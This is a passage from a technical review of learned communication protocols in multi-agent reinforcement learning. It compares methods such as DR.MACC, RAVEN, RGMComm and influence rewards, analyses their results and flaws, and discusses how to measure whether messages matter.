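When the reward function is unknown, a second version, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network to predict the reward from the state and the joint action. This network has as many inputs as COMA's critic, but it is easier to train because its targets are the rewards the agents have just received, which do not depend on anyone's later behaviour.

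The researchers tested both versions on two 10×10 grids. In one, agents had to spread out over landmarks, and in the other they had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. With the exact reward function, the agents always learned good policies. With the learned one, they matched COMA on the landmark task with three agents and beat it with more, though neither did as well as the exact version there. On the prey task, COMA did worse than plain independent REINFORCE with five and eight agents. The researchers tuned the learning rates with three agents and kept them for larger teams, which may explain some of COMA's poor results.

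They also compared the learned networks' outputs with the true values, and COMA's critic generally had larger errors than the reward network. On the prey task with larger teams, the critic's error was small but the agents still played badly, so an accurate critic does not guarantee a good protocol or policy. The researchers think the critic had quickly settled on accurate values for a poor policy and kept the agents on that policy.

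The theory is weaker than the experiments. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* includes a proof that the subtracted terms are an unbiased baseline and that the method therefore converges to a local optimum. The proof treats the whole baseline as independent of the agent's action at step *t*, but this is true only of the term for step *t*, because later terms depend on the states that the action leads to. For example, a single agent might choose between two rooms, one of which gives a reward of 10 on the next step whatever the agent does there, while the other gives nothing. The difference reward is zero in both rooms because no alternative action there would have changed the reward. The agent therefore has no incentive to choose the better room, although the true gradient clearly points towards it. This flaw probably didn't show in the landmark task because each move immediately changes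 the distances that the reward depends on.

### DR.MACC

Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Communication using Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, combined this method with MACC. They presented the result, DR.MACC, at a conference in November 2023, and the proceedings chapter, *Multi-Agent Counterfactual Communication Using Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, came out in 2025. The trainer still asks how the receivers would have acted on another message, but it values their actions with the reward function instead of a joint critic:

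$$G_{cu}(\mathbf m)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,R(s_k,\mathbf u_k)\Big],\qquad \mathbf u_k\sim\pi\big(\cdot\mid o_k,M(\mathbf m_{k-1})\big).$$

The sender's score is this value minus its average over the sender's possible messages. As before, a second term covers messages that influence other messages. If the reward function is unknown, the trainer fits a model of it to the agents' experience, and this version of the method is called DRR.MACC.

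In the parity game, the true bit is still worth 0.2, because the reward for the answer is the whole return. The calculation differs when an action affects later rewards, because a joint critic's value for an action includes everything that follows from it, while the reward function covers only the current step. The formula sums over later steps, but it uses their recorded states, so it leaves out how the receiver's new action would have changed them. If a receiver must walk two steps to a door and is rewarded only on arrival, the first step earns no reward in either direction, and a message that sends it the right way gets no credit for that step. The method suits tasks that reward progress at every step, such as the speaker-listener task.

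Vanneste and colleagues also save memory by reusing numbers already computed to train the actions. They can do this because they prove that a message's score equals the average shortfall of the receivers' actions under the sender's alternative messages. In practice, they replace the team's shortfall with the average of each agent's own. Up to a constant factor, this is exact if the receivers' contributions to the reward add up, but not if, for instance, a door opens only when two receivers push together.

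Their tests used one sender with one, two, four or eight receivers, two-bit messages and five runs each. The best possible score is about −15 whatever the number of receivers. They compared four ways of valuing the receivers' actions, all with the agent-based approximation.

| Receivers | Private critics | Joint critic (MACC) | Learned reward model (DRR.MACC) | True reward function (DR.MACC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
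| 1 | no protocol | about −15 | better than the joint critic | valid protocol |
| 2 | no protocol | falls short of −15 | better than the joint critic | valid protocol |
| 4 | no protocol | about −400 | better than the joint critic | valid protocol |
| 8 | not tested | not tested | about −400 | valid protocol |

The private critics failed because a receiver's own observation does not include the target. In the parity game, a critic that takes only *s*<sub>2</sub> and *a* as input averages over the sender's bit and gives both actions a value of 0. It therefore gives every message a value of 0, even when the receiver follows the rule perfectly. Private critics can be good enough for training actions, as Lyu and colleagues found, but they cannot value messages about things the receiver does not observe.

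The result for the joint critic is hard to reconcile with the 2020 experiments, where MACC with the same agent-based approximation scored −14.66 with three receivers. In 2023 it fell short with only two receivers, and with four it scored −400. That is much worse than ignoring the messages and means that the receivers had not even learned to move sensibly. In 2023 the agents shared network parameters and every method used the same configuration, which may explain some of the difference. Vanneste and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. The discrepancy suggests that MACC's good scores in 2020 depended on favorable settings, and that the joint critic is the fragile part.

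They conclude that the agents' performance depends mainly on the accuracy of the critic or reward function. The figures support this, because the four methods differ only in that component and did better when it was easier to learn. DR.MACC's success with eight receivers shows that asking receivers about other messages can work in larger teams if the trainer can value their answers correctly. But an exact reward function is usually available only in a simulator, and the learned substitute failed with eight receivers.

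## Can messages be designed directly from the receiver's action values?

MACC and DR.MACC value a message through the receivers' current policies, so the sender learns nothing until the receivers begin to respond. A trainer can instead estimate the value of the receiver's actions before any protocol exists, then choose a code to suit those values. A sender with only four symbols has to use the same symbol for many different observations. Two observations can share a symbol without loss if the receiver should do the same thing in both cases, and a critic trained on all agents' observations can identify such pairs.

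### Codes from clusters

*RGMComm* (Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong, 2023) treats the choice of code as a clustering problem. For each observation the sender might have, the trainer lists the critic's Q-values for every combination of what the receiver might see and do. It then assigns the same symbol to observations with similar lists. The trainer measures similarity by cosine distance, which is 0 for lists that point in the same direction and 2 for lists that point in opposite directions.

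In Chen and colleagues' example, the sender has four possible observations and can send one bit, and the receiver has two possible observations and two actions. The receiver earns 33.3 on average without a message and would earn about 39.1 if it could see everything. Chen and colleagues report 38.8 with the one-bit code, but the payoffs they list allow at most 38.05. By either figure, one well-chosen bit recovers most of what the receiver loses by not seeing the sender's observation.

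They also prove that the return lost by sending symbols instead of full observations is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\epsilon}\;n\,Q_{\max},$$

where ε is the average cosine distance between a list and the centre of its cluster, *n* is the number of agents and Q<sub>max</sub> is the length of the longest list. More symbols make tighter clusters and so a smaller bound. In a pursuit game, two symbols brought the team close to a policy that saw everything, and more than four symbols beat it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the symbols being a cleaner signal. But a fully trained policy that sees everything cannot be worse than one that sees less, so the reference policy had not reached its optimum, and "nearly optimal" means close to that reference.

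*Task-Effective Compression of Observations for the Centralized Control of a Multi-agent System* (Mostaani, Vu and colleagues, 2023) groups observations by the best action instead. Its method, ABSA, is for agents that report over low-capacity links to a central controller, which then tells each agent how to move. ABSA first solves the task by Q-learning as if the links had unlimited capacity. If one relay can see every agent's observation, it only has to send a symbol for the best joint action. This loses no performance as long as there are at least as many symbols as joint actions, which is 25 for two agents with five moves each.

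Without a relay, each agent has only its own observation. It finds the action that is most often best given that observation, and assigns the same symbol to observations that lead to similar actions.

### How averaging can cancel a message's value

"Most often best" is an average over what the other agents see, and such averages can hide what the receiver needs to know. *RAVEN* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two types of sender observation and two receiver contexts. In each context, the better action under one type is the worse one under the other. This is the same as the parity game, with *s*<sub>1</sub> as the type and *s*<sub>2</sub> as the context. Each cell below gives the reward for *a* = 0 and then for *a* = 1.

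| | Receiver sees *s*<sub>2</sub> = 0 | Receiver sees *s*<sub>2</sub> = 1 | Average over *s*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender sees *s*<sub>1</sub> = 0 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| Sender sees *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the last column the sender's two bits look identical, so the averages give no basis for separating them in a code. If both bits get the same symbol, the receiver has to guess. In each of the other columns, the two bits call for opposite actions. The sender doesn't need to know *s*<sub>2</sub> to send a useful symbol, because the receiver combines the message with *s*<sub>2</sub>. The same symbol can then mean "play 0" in one context and "play 1" in the other, without using extra bits. Sun and colleagues compare this to Wyner–Ziv coding, a 1976 result in information theory about compressing data for a decoder that already has related information.

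The private critics in the DR.MACC experiments had the mirror image of this problem, because they averaged over the sender's bit.

Sun and colleagues criticize both RGMComm and ABSA for averaging over the receiver's context. The criticism applies to ABSA without a relay. If the controller chooses *a* for an agent that sees only *s*<sub>1</sub>, each action is best half the time, whatever the value of *s*<sub>1</sub>. The criticism doesn't apply to RGMComm as Chen and colleagues define it, because their lists keep separate entries for each observation the receiver might have. In the parity game, the two lists are (+1, −1, −1, +1) and (−1, +1, +1, −1), and their cosine distance is 2, the largest possible.

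RGMComm has a different weakness, because cosine distance depends on the general level of the values. If the team also received a bonus of 10 in every game, the lists would become (11, 9, 9, 11) and (9, 11, 11, 9), and their distance would drop from 2 to 0.02, although the receiver's decision would not change. Chen and colleagues normalise the lists before clustering, which may reduce this effect.

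### How RAVEN builds its code

RAVEN has two versions. The offline version builds a code once from a trained critic, called the teacher. The channel carries one of four symbols (two bits) and delivers it one step late.

1. The trainer trains the teacher, a Q-network that takes in all the agents' observations, for 1.2 million steps.
2. It takes about 20,000 recorded steps and pairs what the sender saw at each step with what the receiver saw at the next, when a symbol would have arrived. The teacher supplies the values of the receiver's actions, averaged over the partner's actions as though the partner moved at random.
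3. It centres these values by subtracting their mean, so that values of 10, 12 and 11 become −1, +1 and 0. Only the differences between actions remain, and a flat bonus disappears.
4. It clusters the sender's observations into twelve types, and the receiver's situations into twelve conditions. The clustering of receiver situations gives more weight to features that strongly affect the differences between actions.
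5. It fills in a table with the average centred values for each type in each condition, and pulls cells with few records towards the type's overall average.
6. It tries all 611,501 ways of sorting twelve types into four groups and keeps the one that loses the least detail from the table.
7. It trains the sender's network to output the symbol for each observation's group, then freezes the network.
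8. It trains the receivers on the frozen sender's symbols, scoring their actions with the teacher. The receivers use their full observations, and nobody computes types or conditions after training.

Step 6 depends on the cost of giving two groups of types the same symbol:

$$\Delta=\sum_{c,a}\frac{v_1v_2}{v_1+v_2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2.$$

The sum runs over receiver conditions *c* and actions *a*. The *v*s are the two groups' shares of the records in each cell of the table, and the μs are their average centred values in that cell. Every term is zero or positive, so a disagreement in one condition cannot offset a disagreement in another.

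In the parity game, each combination of *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and *a* has a share of 1/8, and the two types differ by 2 in all four cells. Each cell therefore contributes 1/16 × 4 = 1/4, and merging the types gives a total loss of 1. With a single condition that covers both values of *s*<sub>2</sub>, the μs are all zero, so merging gives no loss.

The code doesn't depend on the receiver's current policy, so the trainer can separate the sender's two bits before any receiver exists. Freezing the sender then gives the receivers a fixed partner.

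### Results on navigation

Sun and colleagues tested RAVEN on eight navigation settings. In the pair task, each of two agents knows only the other's goal. In the rings, each agent knows only the next agent's goal. The other four use the speaker-listener task with one to six receivers. The table gives average returns over five runs; closer to zero is better.

| Setting | RAVEN, offline | RAVEN, online | SLIM | NDQ | CACOM | ExpoComm |
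|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | −9.59 | −12.35 | −18.81 | −21.34 | −17.25 | −14.98 |
| Ring of 3 | −11.47 | −15.21 | −18.79 | −19.98 | −17.84 | −17.35 |
| Ring of 4 | −13.74 | −17.86 | −20.02 | −20.06 | −17.89 | −17.92 |
| Ring of 6 | −18.15 | −17.96 | −20.13 | −24.32 | −17.78 | −17.94 |
| 1 receiver | −7.70 | −7.86 | −11.89 | −14.19 | −12.64 | −15.42 |
| 2 receivers | −7.86 | −9.13 | −12.10 | −15.08 | −9.65 | −14.16 |
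| 4 receivers | −7.92 | −9.82 | −12.19 | −20.52 | −10.68 | −13.66 |
| 6 receivers | −7.82 | −9.23 | −12.26 | −24.60 | −13.81 | −13.98 |
| Bits per message | 2 | 2 | 2 | 96 | 24, plus an 8-bit request | 2,048 |

The offline version did best in seven of the eight settings. In the ring of six, it lost only 0.41 when the researchers removed all its messages, so communicating with one neighbour helps little there.

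The speaker-listener results are weaker evidence about the code than the table suggests. In those four settings the trainer uses the three target colours as the sender's types, and there are four symbols, so the best code gives each colour its own symbol. RAVEN therefore starts with the protocol that the other methods have to discover. This does make it reliable. Its standard deviation across runs was at most 0.21, while that of SLIM and CACOM was about 3 to 5, because some of their runs solved the task and others did not.

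The pair task and the rings are a better test of the code, because the sender's types come from clustering everything it observes. Sun and colleagues ran ten seeds on the pair task, changing one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Return |
|---|---|
| Full method | −9.45 |
| Receiver conditions from unweighted clusters | −13.54 |
| Learned four-symbol channel in place of the built code | −14.49 |
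| Sender keeps learning alongside the receivers | −14.57 |
| Receiver conditions based on its full observation | −16.99 |
| No receiver conditions | −17.63 |
| No messages | −19.27 |

Messages add 9.82 points in total, and removing the receiver conditions loses 8.18 of them, or 83%. This is strong evidence that averaging over the receiver's context does harm. It isn't evidence against RGMComm, because RGMComm averages differently and the researchers did not run it. They also did not run ABSA or SeqComm-DFL.

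The teacher scored about −8.5 with full information, so two bits recovered roughly nine-tenths of the gap between silence and full information. But the task needs very little communication, because the goal stays fixed for the whole episode and one message is enough to convey it. When the sender transmitted only one symbol, at the first step, and the receiver remembered it, the return barely changed (−9.84, against −9.78 with a symbol at every step).

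The comparisons with other methods are somewhat biased towards RAVEN. Sun and colleagues ran the other methods with default settings, without tuning them for these tasks. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) introduced SLIM, the only other method in the table with RAVEN's two-bit budget, for continuous messages that arrive within the same time step. Here it had to use four symbols that arrive a step late. MACC diverged, with returns from −38 to −166. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its critic, which they say credits a message in the step when it is sent. But MACC's 2020 formulas credit the receivers' actions one step later, so the failure probably comes from their reimplementation.

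### A version without a teacher

The online version trains everything together using QMIX, a Q-learning method in which each agent has its own action values and a mixing network combines them into a value for the team. The mixing network is used only during training. Its output never falls when one agent's value rises, so each agent can choose its own best action without lowering the team's value.

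The sender's network scores the four symbols and transmits the one with the highest score. During training, the trainer calculates the receiver's action values twice, once from the symbols and once from the 64 numbers in the sender's internal state that the symbol had to summarise. An additional loss moves the differences between action values in the first set closer to those in the second.

This version is a hybrid because it sends gradients back through the symbol with a straight-through estimator. As in DIAL, the receivers' Q-learning error reaches the sender's whole network by that path. The additional loss adjusts only the layer that picks the symbol and the table that decodes it. Because of the straight-through path, this version needs access to the receiver's network, and its gradients are biased. Offline RAVEN passes no gradient through the message.

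Its clearest result is on a pursuit task, where three agents on a 5-by-5 grid see only adjacent cells and must all reach the same target within 20 steps. The success rate was 96.0% with the two-bit channel and 53.2% for the same network without messages. The 95% interval for the gain is wide, from 15.5 to 70.2 percentage points, but all five runs improved. In the runs without messages, the success rate fell to 10–14% during training and then recovered slowly, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

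On the hardest of five StarCraft maps, online RAVEN won 87.4% of battles, compared with 57.8% for ordinary QMIX and 94.5% for a version of ExpoComm with 4,096-bit messages. Sun and colleagues did not run their matched version without messages on StarCraft, so it is unclear how much of the gain over QMIX comes from communication.

### What the offline version requires

The largest requirement is a teacher that has already solved the task with full information. Training the receivers then involves summing the teacher's values over every joint action. Two agents with five moves each have 25 joint actions, and each extra agent multiplies that number by five. For the rings, the teacher's value was a sum of one term per agent, which cannot represent the value of opening a door that two agents must push together.

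The search over codes is exact only for the table, so its result depends on the clustering that produced the types and conditions. The computation also grows quickly, since there are about 45 billion ways to divide twenty types into four groups.

Sun and colleagues prove that the receiver's expected loss on one decision, compared with the best action, is at most

$$2\epsilon_Q+s_Q\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,\mathcal R}+\epsilon_{rec}+2Bq.$$

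Here ε<sub>Q</sub> is the teacher's error and *s*<sub>Q</sub> is the scale of its values. |𝒜| is the number of actions, and 𝓡 is the error in the centred values that remains when the receiver knows the symbol and its own observation. ε<sub>rec</sub> is the receiver's shortfall, *B* is the largest possible payoff, and *q* is the probability that the sender's network emits the wrong symbol. Of these terms, a better code reduces only 𝓡. The proof assumes that the teacher, the partner's behaviour and the distribution of situations are fixed. It covers a single step, so it does not bound the return over an episode.

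Assuming that the partner moves at random could also distort the code. In the Climb Game, a random partner makes the safe action look better than the best one, so a code built from those values would preserve the wrong preference. The assumption matters less in navigation, because the best way to a landmark rarely depends on the partner's next move.

### Scoring a message by the receiver's best value

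Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, also train messages on the receiver's action values, but without building a code. Their method, SeqComm-DFL, scores a message *m* by how much it raises the value of the receiver's best action:

$$\Delta Q(m)=\max_a Q(o,m,a)-\max_a Q(o,\varnothing,a).$$

Here *o* is the receiver's observation and ∅ is an empty message. A message that leaves the receiver's best value unchanged scores zero, however much information it carries. The messages are real-valued vectors and gradients pass through them, so the method doesn't suit a non-differentiable channel.

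The parity game shows a weakness in this score. Suppose the sender has told the truth 60% of the time and the receiver's Q-values reflect this. Without a message, both of the receiver's actions are worth 0. With either message, its best action is worth 0.2. A true message and a false one therefore both score +0.2, whereas MACC would give them opposite scores. With a continuous message *z*, the best value is 0.2|*z*|, so the gradient pushes *z* further from 0 in whichever direction it already points. The score rewards messages that raise the reward the receiver expects, whether or not they are true. Accuracy has to come from the rest of the training objective, which compares the Q-values with actual rewards.

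In SeqComm-DFL, agents also act in sequence, so that later ones can use earlier ones' messages. One extra loss rewards messages that change the receiver's behaviour, much like MACC's social loss. On four StarCraft maps, SeqComm-DFL's win rate was 13 to 15 percentage points higher than that of SeqComm, the earlier method it builds on.

In a simulated hospital, three communicating specialists, each seeing only part of a patient's risks, scored between −70 and −30, while a method without communication levelled off at −200. Amoh and colleagues describe this as four to six times higher, but a ratio of negative rewards has no clear meaning, and they designed the hospital so that doctors who cannot communicate must do badly. They also report that removing the value-based loss lowers performance by 12%, but their percentages for removing three parts of the method are identical in the hospital and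 StarCraft. Such a match between two very different tasks suggests a reporting error, so it remains unclear how much the value-based loss contributes.

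## Why do agents often fail to find a protocol, and what helps?

RAVEN's offline version builds its code before any receiver exists, so the receivers learn from a sender whose messages already have meaning. In most of the other methods, the sender and receiver start learning together from random behaviour, and each can learn to use the channel only if the other already does.

### The deadlock

Suppose that in the parity game the receiver picks each action half the time whatever the message, and the sender emits each bit half the time whatever it sees. The sender's learning signal is then zero on average under every method from RIAL to MACC. The receiver also gains nothing by using the message, which carries no information about *s*<sub>1</sub>.

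In the parity game, this deadlock is unstable. Let *p* again be the probability that the receiver follows the rule and *q* the probability that the sender emits *m* = *s*<sub>1</sub>. If chance moves both slightly above one half, the team's reward pushes both higher. An entropy bonus, a small reward for random behaviour that developers add to keep agents exploring, pushes both back toward one half. With weight β, its slope for the sender is about −4β(*q* − ½), against 4(*p* − ½) from the team's reward. The bonus would need a weight above 1 to hold both agents at one half, and typical weights are nearer 0.01.

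The deadlock is harder to escape when the receiver has a good option that needs no message. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a task has a single best policy without communication, a receiver should ignore any sender that is close to random. Suppose the parity game had a third action that always gives a reward of 0.2. Following the rule gives an average reward of 2*q* − 1, so it beats the third action only when *q* is above 0.6. Following the opposite rule beats it only when *q* is below 0.4. Between those values, the receiver does best to take the third action every time, and the sender then has nothing to learn from. In the speaker-listener task, walking to the middle of the landmarks is a similar option.

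A badly designed game can also give agents no reason to communicate. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a parity-style game whose payoffs made the same pair of actions the best choice for both parities. The agents settled on that pair, and their messages carried no information. Because that pair was already the best choice, better training would not have led them to communicate.

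### Biases towards informing and responding

Eccles and colleagues add one loss for the sender and one for the receiver. Each loss gives its agent a reason to use the channel while the other agent still ignores it.

The sender's loss encourages *positive signalling*, which means sending different messages in different situations. Let *x* be everything the sender has observed and done, π(·|*x*) its message probabilities, and π̄ the average of those probabilities over all situations. With *H* for entropy, a measure of randomness, the loss is

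$$\mathcal L_{signal}=-\lambda\,H(\bar\pi)+\mathbb E_x\Big[\big(H(\pi(\cdot|x))-H_{target}\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term rewards the agent for using all the messages about equally often overall. The second pushes the randomness of its message choice in any one situation towards a target, usually about half the maximum.

Eccles and colleagues found that the more obvious choice, maximising the mutual information between message and situation (how much one reveals about the other), led to poor solutions. They suspect the shape of the loss is the cause. The best policies are fully deterministic ones, at which the gradient of the entropy is infinite, and a sender with very little randomness cannot move gradually from one message to another. In one experiment they used 20 messages and a target entropy of 1.0. An even choice between two messages has an entropy of only 0.69, so a sender could pass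 through such a mixture while changing its code.

In the parity game, half the maximum entropy corresponds to *q* ≈ 0.89 or *q* ≈ 0.11. The loss moves the sender to one of these values without help from the receiver. At 0.89, following the rule gives an expected reward of 0.78, which is enough to draw the receiver away from the third action, which gives 0.2.

The receiver's loss encourages *positive listening*, meaning that it acts differently on different messages:

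$$\mathcal L_{listen}=-\sum_a\big|\pi(a|x)-\bar\pi(a|x')\big|.$$

Here *x* is the receiver's history and *x*′ is the same history with all past messages removed. Removing only the latest message brought no improvement. To estimate π̄, the trainer runs the receiver's network with zeros in place of the messages and trains it to predict the receiver's actions when it has the messages. In the parity game, the loss pushes *p* towards 0 or 1, as MACC's social loss does.

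Neither loss depends on the task. A sender that also saw an irrelevant bit could satisfy the first loss by reporting that bit. Eccles and colleagues say that most policies that satisfy these losses earn little reward, and that most ways of responding to messages do harm until the sender has a good protocol. They intend the losses only to get agents using the channel, so that the team's reward can then improve the protocol.

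The experiments used two tasks, with 50 runs per setting and each agent trained separately. In the first task, the sender and receiver each see a handwritten digit. The sender picks one of 20 messages, and the receiver must name the sum of the two digits. Without communication, the best possible average reward is 0.1, and a run counts as successful if its average reward is above 0.2.

In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent can see treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but cannot reach it. The other can reach it but sees only what is nearby. The first agent sends one of five symbols at every step. A run counts as successful if it scores above 13, the best result of 50 runs without communication.

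| Extra loss | Digit sums: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average reward, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Poor tuning is unlikely to explain why agents fail on the digit task without extra losses. Eccles and colleagues tried entropy bonuses from 0 to 0.3, and none gave better results than not communicating.

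Eccles and colleagues also calculated, throughout training, how much each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel given the other's current behaviour. Without the extra losses, both agents' potential gains stayed low. The sender's rose first with the listening loss, and the receiver's rose first with the signalling loss. This is good evidence that the losses break the deadlock as intended.

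The losses did not produce the best protocols. In the median Treasure Hunt run, the sender went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there. With the channel fixed to the symbol for that tunnel, the receiver reached the tunnel in about 36 steps instead of 101, so the symbol did guide its movements.

### Rewarding influence

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) reward the sender for changing what receivers do. For one message and one receiver, the trainer takes these steps.

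1. It records the receiver's action probabilities after the message *m* that the sender emitted, given the receiver's observation *o*.
2. It replaces *m* with other messages, keeps everything else the same, and records the probabilities again.
3. It averages these probabilities, weighting each message by how likely it was. The result, *p*(*a*|*o*), describes a receiver that takes no notice of the sender.
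4. It rewards the sender with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

$$c(m)=\sum_a p(a|m,o)\,\log\frac{p(a|m,o)}{p(a|o)}.$$

The sender's total reward is α times its ordinary reward plus β times its influence reward, which is summed over receivers if there are several. On average, the influence reward for each receiver equals the mutual information between the message and that receiver's action.

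The influence reward uses the same counterfactual comparison as MACC, but MACC also measures whether the change in behaviour helps. In the parity game, suppose the receiver follows the rule with probability 0.6 and the sender picks its bit at random. Either bit changes the receiver's probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), so each earns an influence reward of 0.020, whereas MACC gives the true bit +0.2 and the false one −0.2. If the receiver ignores messages, both bits earn zero influence reward, so this reward does not break the deadlock.

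An influence reward can even favour the wrong message. Suppose the sender already emits the true bit 90% of the time, and the trainer weights the alternatives by the sender's probabilities. The reward is 0.0008 for the true bit and 0.065 for the false bit, because a rare message moves the receiver further from its average behaviour.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages should still be useful. Their receivers learn from the environment's reward alone and can ignore any message, so a receiver should respond only if doing so increases its reward. The argument is strongest for a receiver that has already learned which messages help. A partly trained receiver may respond by accident, and the parity game's rewards don't correct this while the sender's bits are random.

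The experiments used two games in which five agents collect apples, each for its own reward. In Cleanup, an agent has to clean a river before apples will grow. In Harvest, apples grow back slowly if the agents pick too many. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actor-critic agents | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
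| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from a learned model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

The agents in the first row have no message channel, so they are not the right comparison for those in the third. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that learned what messages to send from the environment's reward alone, and the influence agents earned significantly more than those agents for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message policy no environmental reward (α = 0). The results come from the best settings found, with five seeds each. The researchers excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because its failure left more apples for the others and raised the total reward.

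Agents that responded more to messages also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and seeds. This fits the argument that influential messages are useful, but settings that help agents learn in general could raise both quantities. Jaques and colleagues add that agents benefit from being honest in these games because they meet repeatedly, so a sender that misled a receiver would lose its influence. This may not hold in a single encounter.

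On the digit task, the influence reward failed in all 50 runs by Eccles and colleagues, who tried weights from 0.01 to 10. It also didn't significantly improve results in Treasure Hunt. Their explanation for the digit task matches the parity calculation in that, for a fixed receiver, the most influential message is unrelated to what the sender sees. The reward may therefore suit games where receivers already respond to one another for other reasons. In Cleanup, for example, an agent's movements can reveal whether there are apples nearby.

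Later results with influence rewards are mixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) found that agents that learned without an influence objective needed almost twice as many interactions to adapt to new environments. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) also rewards agents for being influenced. When both agents sought only to influence, a sender with private information had more trouble directing its partner to the correct half of a line. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* rewarded messages for their effect on the receiver's estimate of its return and made several other changes, but still found learned protocols fragile.

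### Finding the channel first

Some channels work only in certain places, such as a laser link between satellites that needs a clear line of sight. Agents then have to find the channel before they can learn a protocol, and reaching it brings no immediate reward. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in a maze with phone booths. ("Cheap talk" is the game theorists' term for messages that cost nothing to send.)

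The sender and receiver are in separate rooms. The receiver has to leave through one of two exits, and only the sender knows which is correct. The reward is 1 for the right exit and −0.5 for the wrong one, so a receiver that guesses gets 0.25 on average. The sender can tell the receiver which exit to take only when both are in working booths.

Lo and colleagues add the mutual information between the sender's action *A* and the receiver's next observation *O* to the team's reward:

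$$R'=R+\beta\,I(A;O),\qquad I(A;O)=\sum_{a,o}p(a,o)\log\frac{p(a,o)}{p(a)\,p(o)}.$$

This reward depends on what reaches the receiver, whether or not the receiver responds, so the deadlock does not arise at this stage. If the sender chooses between its two hints at random, the mutual information is one bit when both agents are in working booths and zero elsewhere. If the booth drops half the messages, the mutual information falls to half a bit.

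The sender receives the reward for being in the booth whether or not it sends anything. Lo and colleagues therefore also add the mutual information to the training loss, which pushes the sender to use its hints. During this stage they also use off-belief learning, a method that keeps agents from reading conventions into each other's actions, so that neither hint acquires a meaning too early. In the second stage, the agents learn what the hints mean through DIAL.

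The full method found the booth in the fewest possible steps and then earned clearly more than guessing would. Independent Q-learning, QMIX, a policy-gradient method with a centralised critic, and Q-learning with the influence reward all stayed at 0.25. The agents also did no better than guessing when either the mutual information or DIAL was removed from the full method.

In a second maze with three booths, a sender given a bonus for reaching any working booth went to a nearby one that dropped messages. A sender given the mutual-information reward chose the reliable booth, though less consistently when the noisy booth dropped only 10% of messages.

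The evidence comes from small mazes with four runs per method. The trainer also needs a simulator that can show how each action would have changed the receiver's observation. Lo and colleagues chose by trial when to switch from the first stage to the second.

### Does the message matter?

Agents can appear to have a protocol even when receivers ignore the messages. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They found that most published measures test only for signalling. Eccles and colleagues later turned both concepts into losses.

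One such measure is *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between a sender's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

$$SC=\sum_{a,m}p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

A high value means that the message predicts what the sender will do, which looks like an agent announcing its plans.

Lowe and colleagues tested the measure on two agents that play a new game each round, with random payoffs that both can see. The agents exchange messages and then act at the same time. The researchers compared normal training with three variations, and the table shows speaker consistency for three different numbers of actions per agent.

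| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered in place of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the second row, messages could not affect anyone, yet the senders still seemed to announce their plans. With two actions, the average reward was also about the same, 1.42 against 1.43. The senders seemed to announce their plans because their actions and messages came from a shared network. To choose actions, the network's last layer separates situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output that reads from this layer will tend to match the action. The effect nearly vanished with separate networks.

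To test listening, the researchers proposed the *causal influence of communication*, which measures how much the receiver's action probabilities change when the experimenter changes only the message. In 89.3% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight, the result was within 2% of the value for a message with no effect.

A measure of communication can miss a real protocol if it averages over situations too early. Instantaneous coordination, for example, is the mutual information between the sender's message and the receiver's next action over all games. In the parity game with a perfect protocol, *m* = 1 leads to *a* = 1 when *s*<sub>2</sub> = 0 and to *a* = 0 when *s*<sub>2</sub> = 1. Over many games the message and action are therefore unrelated, and the measure is zero even though the receiver's action depends on the message in every game. Calculated separately for each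 value of *s*<sub>2</sub>, the mutual information is one bit. Jaques and colleagues used instantaneous coordination to compare their agents, so this weakness could partly explain the low scores of their ordinary agents.

Lowe and colleagues also advise against testing a channel by switching it off after training. A network may fail on an input of all zeros simply because it has never seen one. They recommend training a second team from scratch without the channel.

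Similar tests apply to language models that pass one another internal numbers. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) gives the receiver one of four inputs: the sender's message about the current problem, the same sender's message about a different problem, a message the receiver produced itself with the same amount of computation, or nothing. Comparing the first two shows whether the message's content matters, and comparing the first with the third shows whether a separate sender adds anything.

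### Two bits designed by hand, two bits learned

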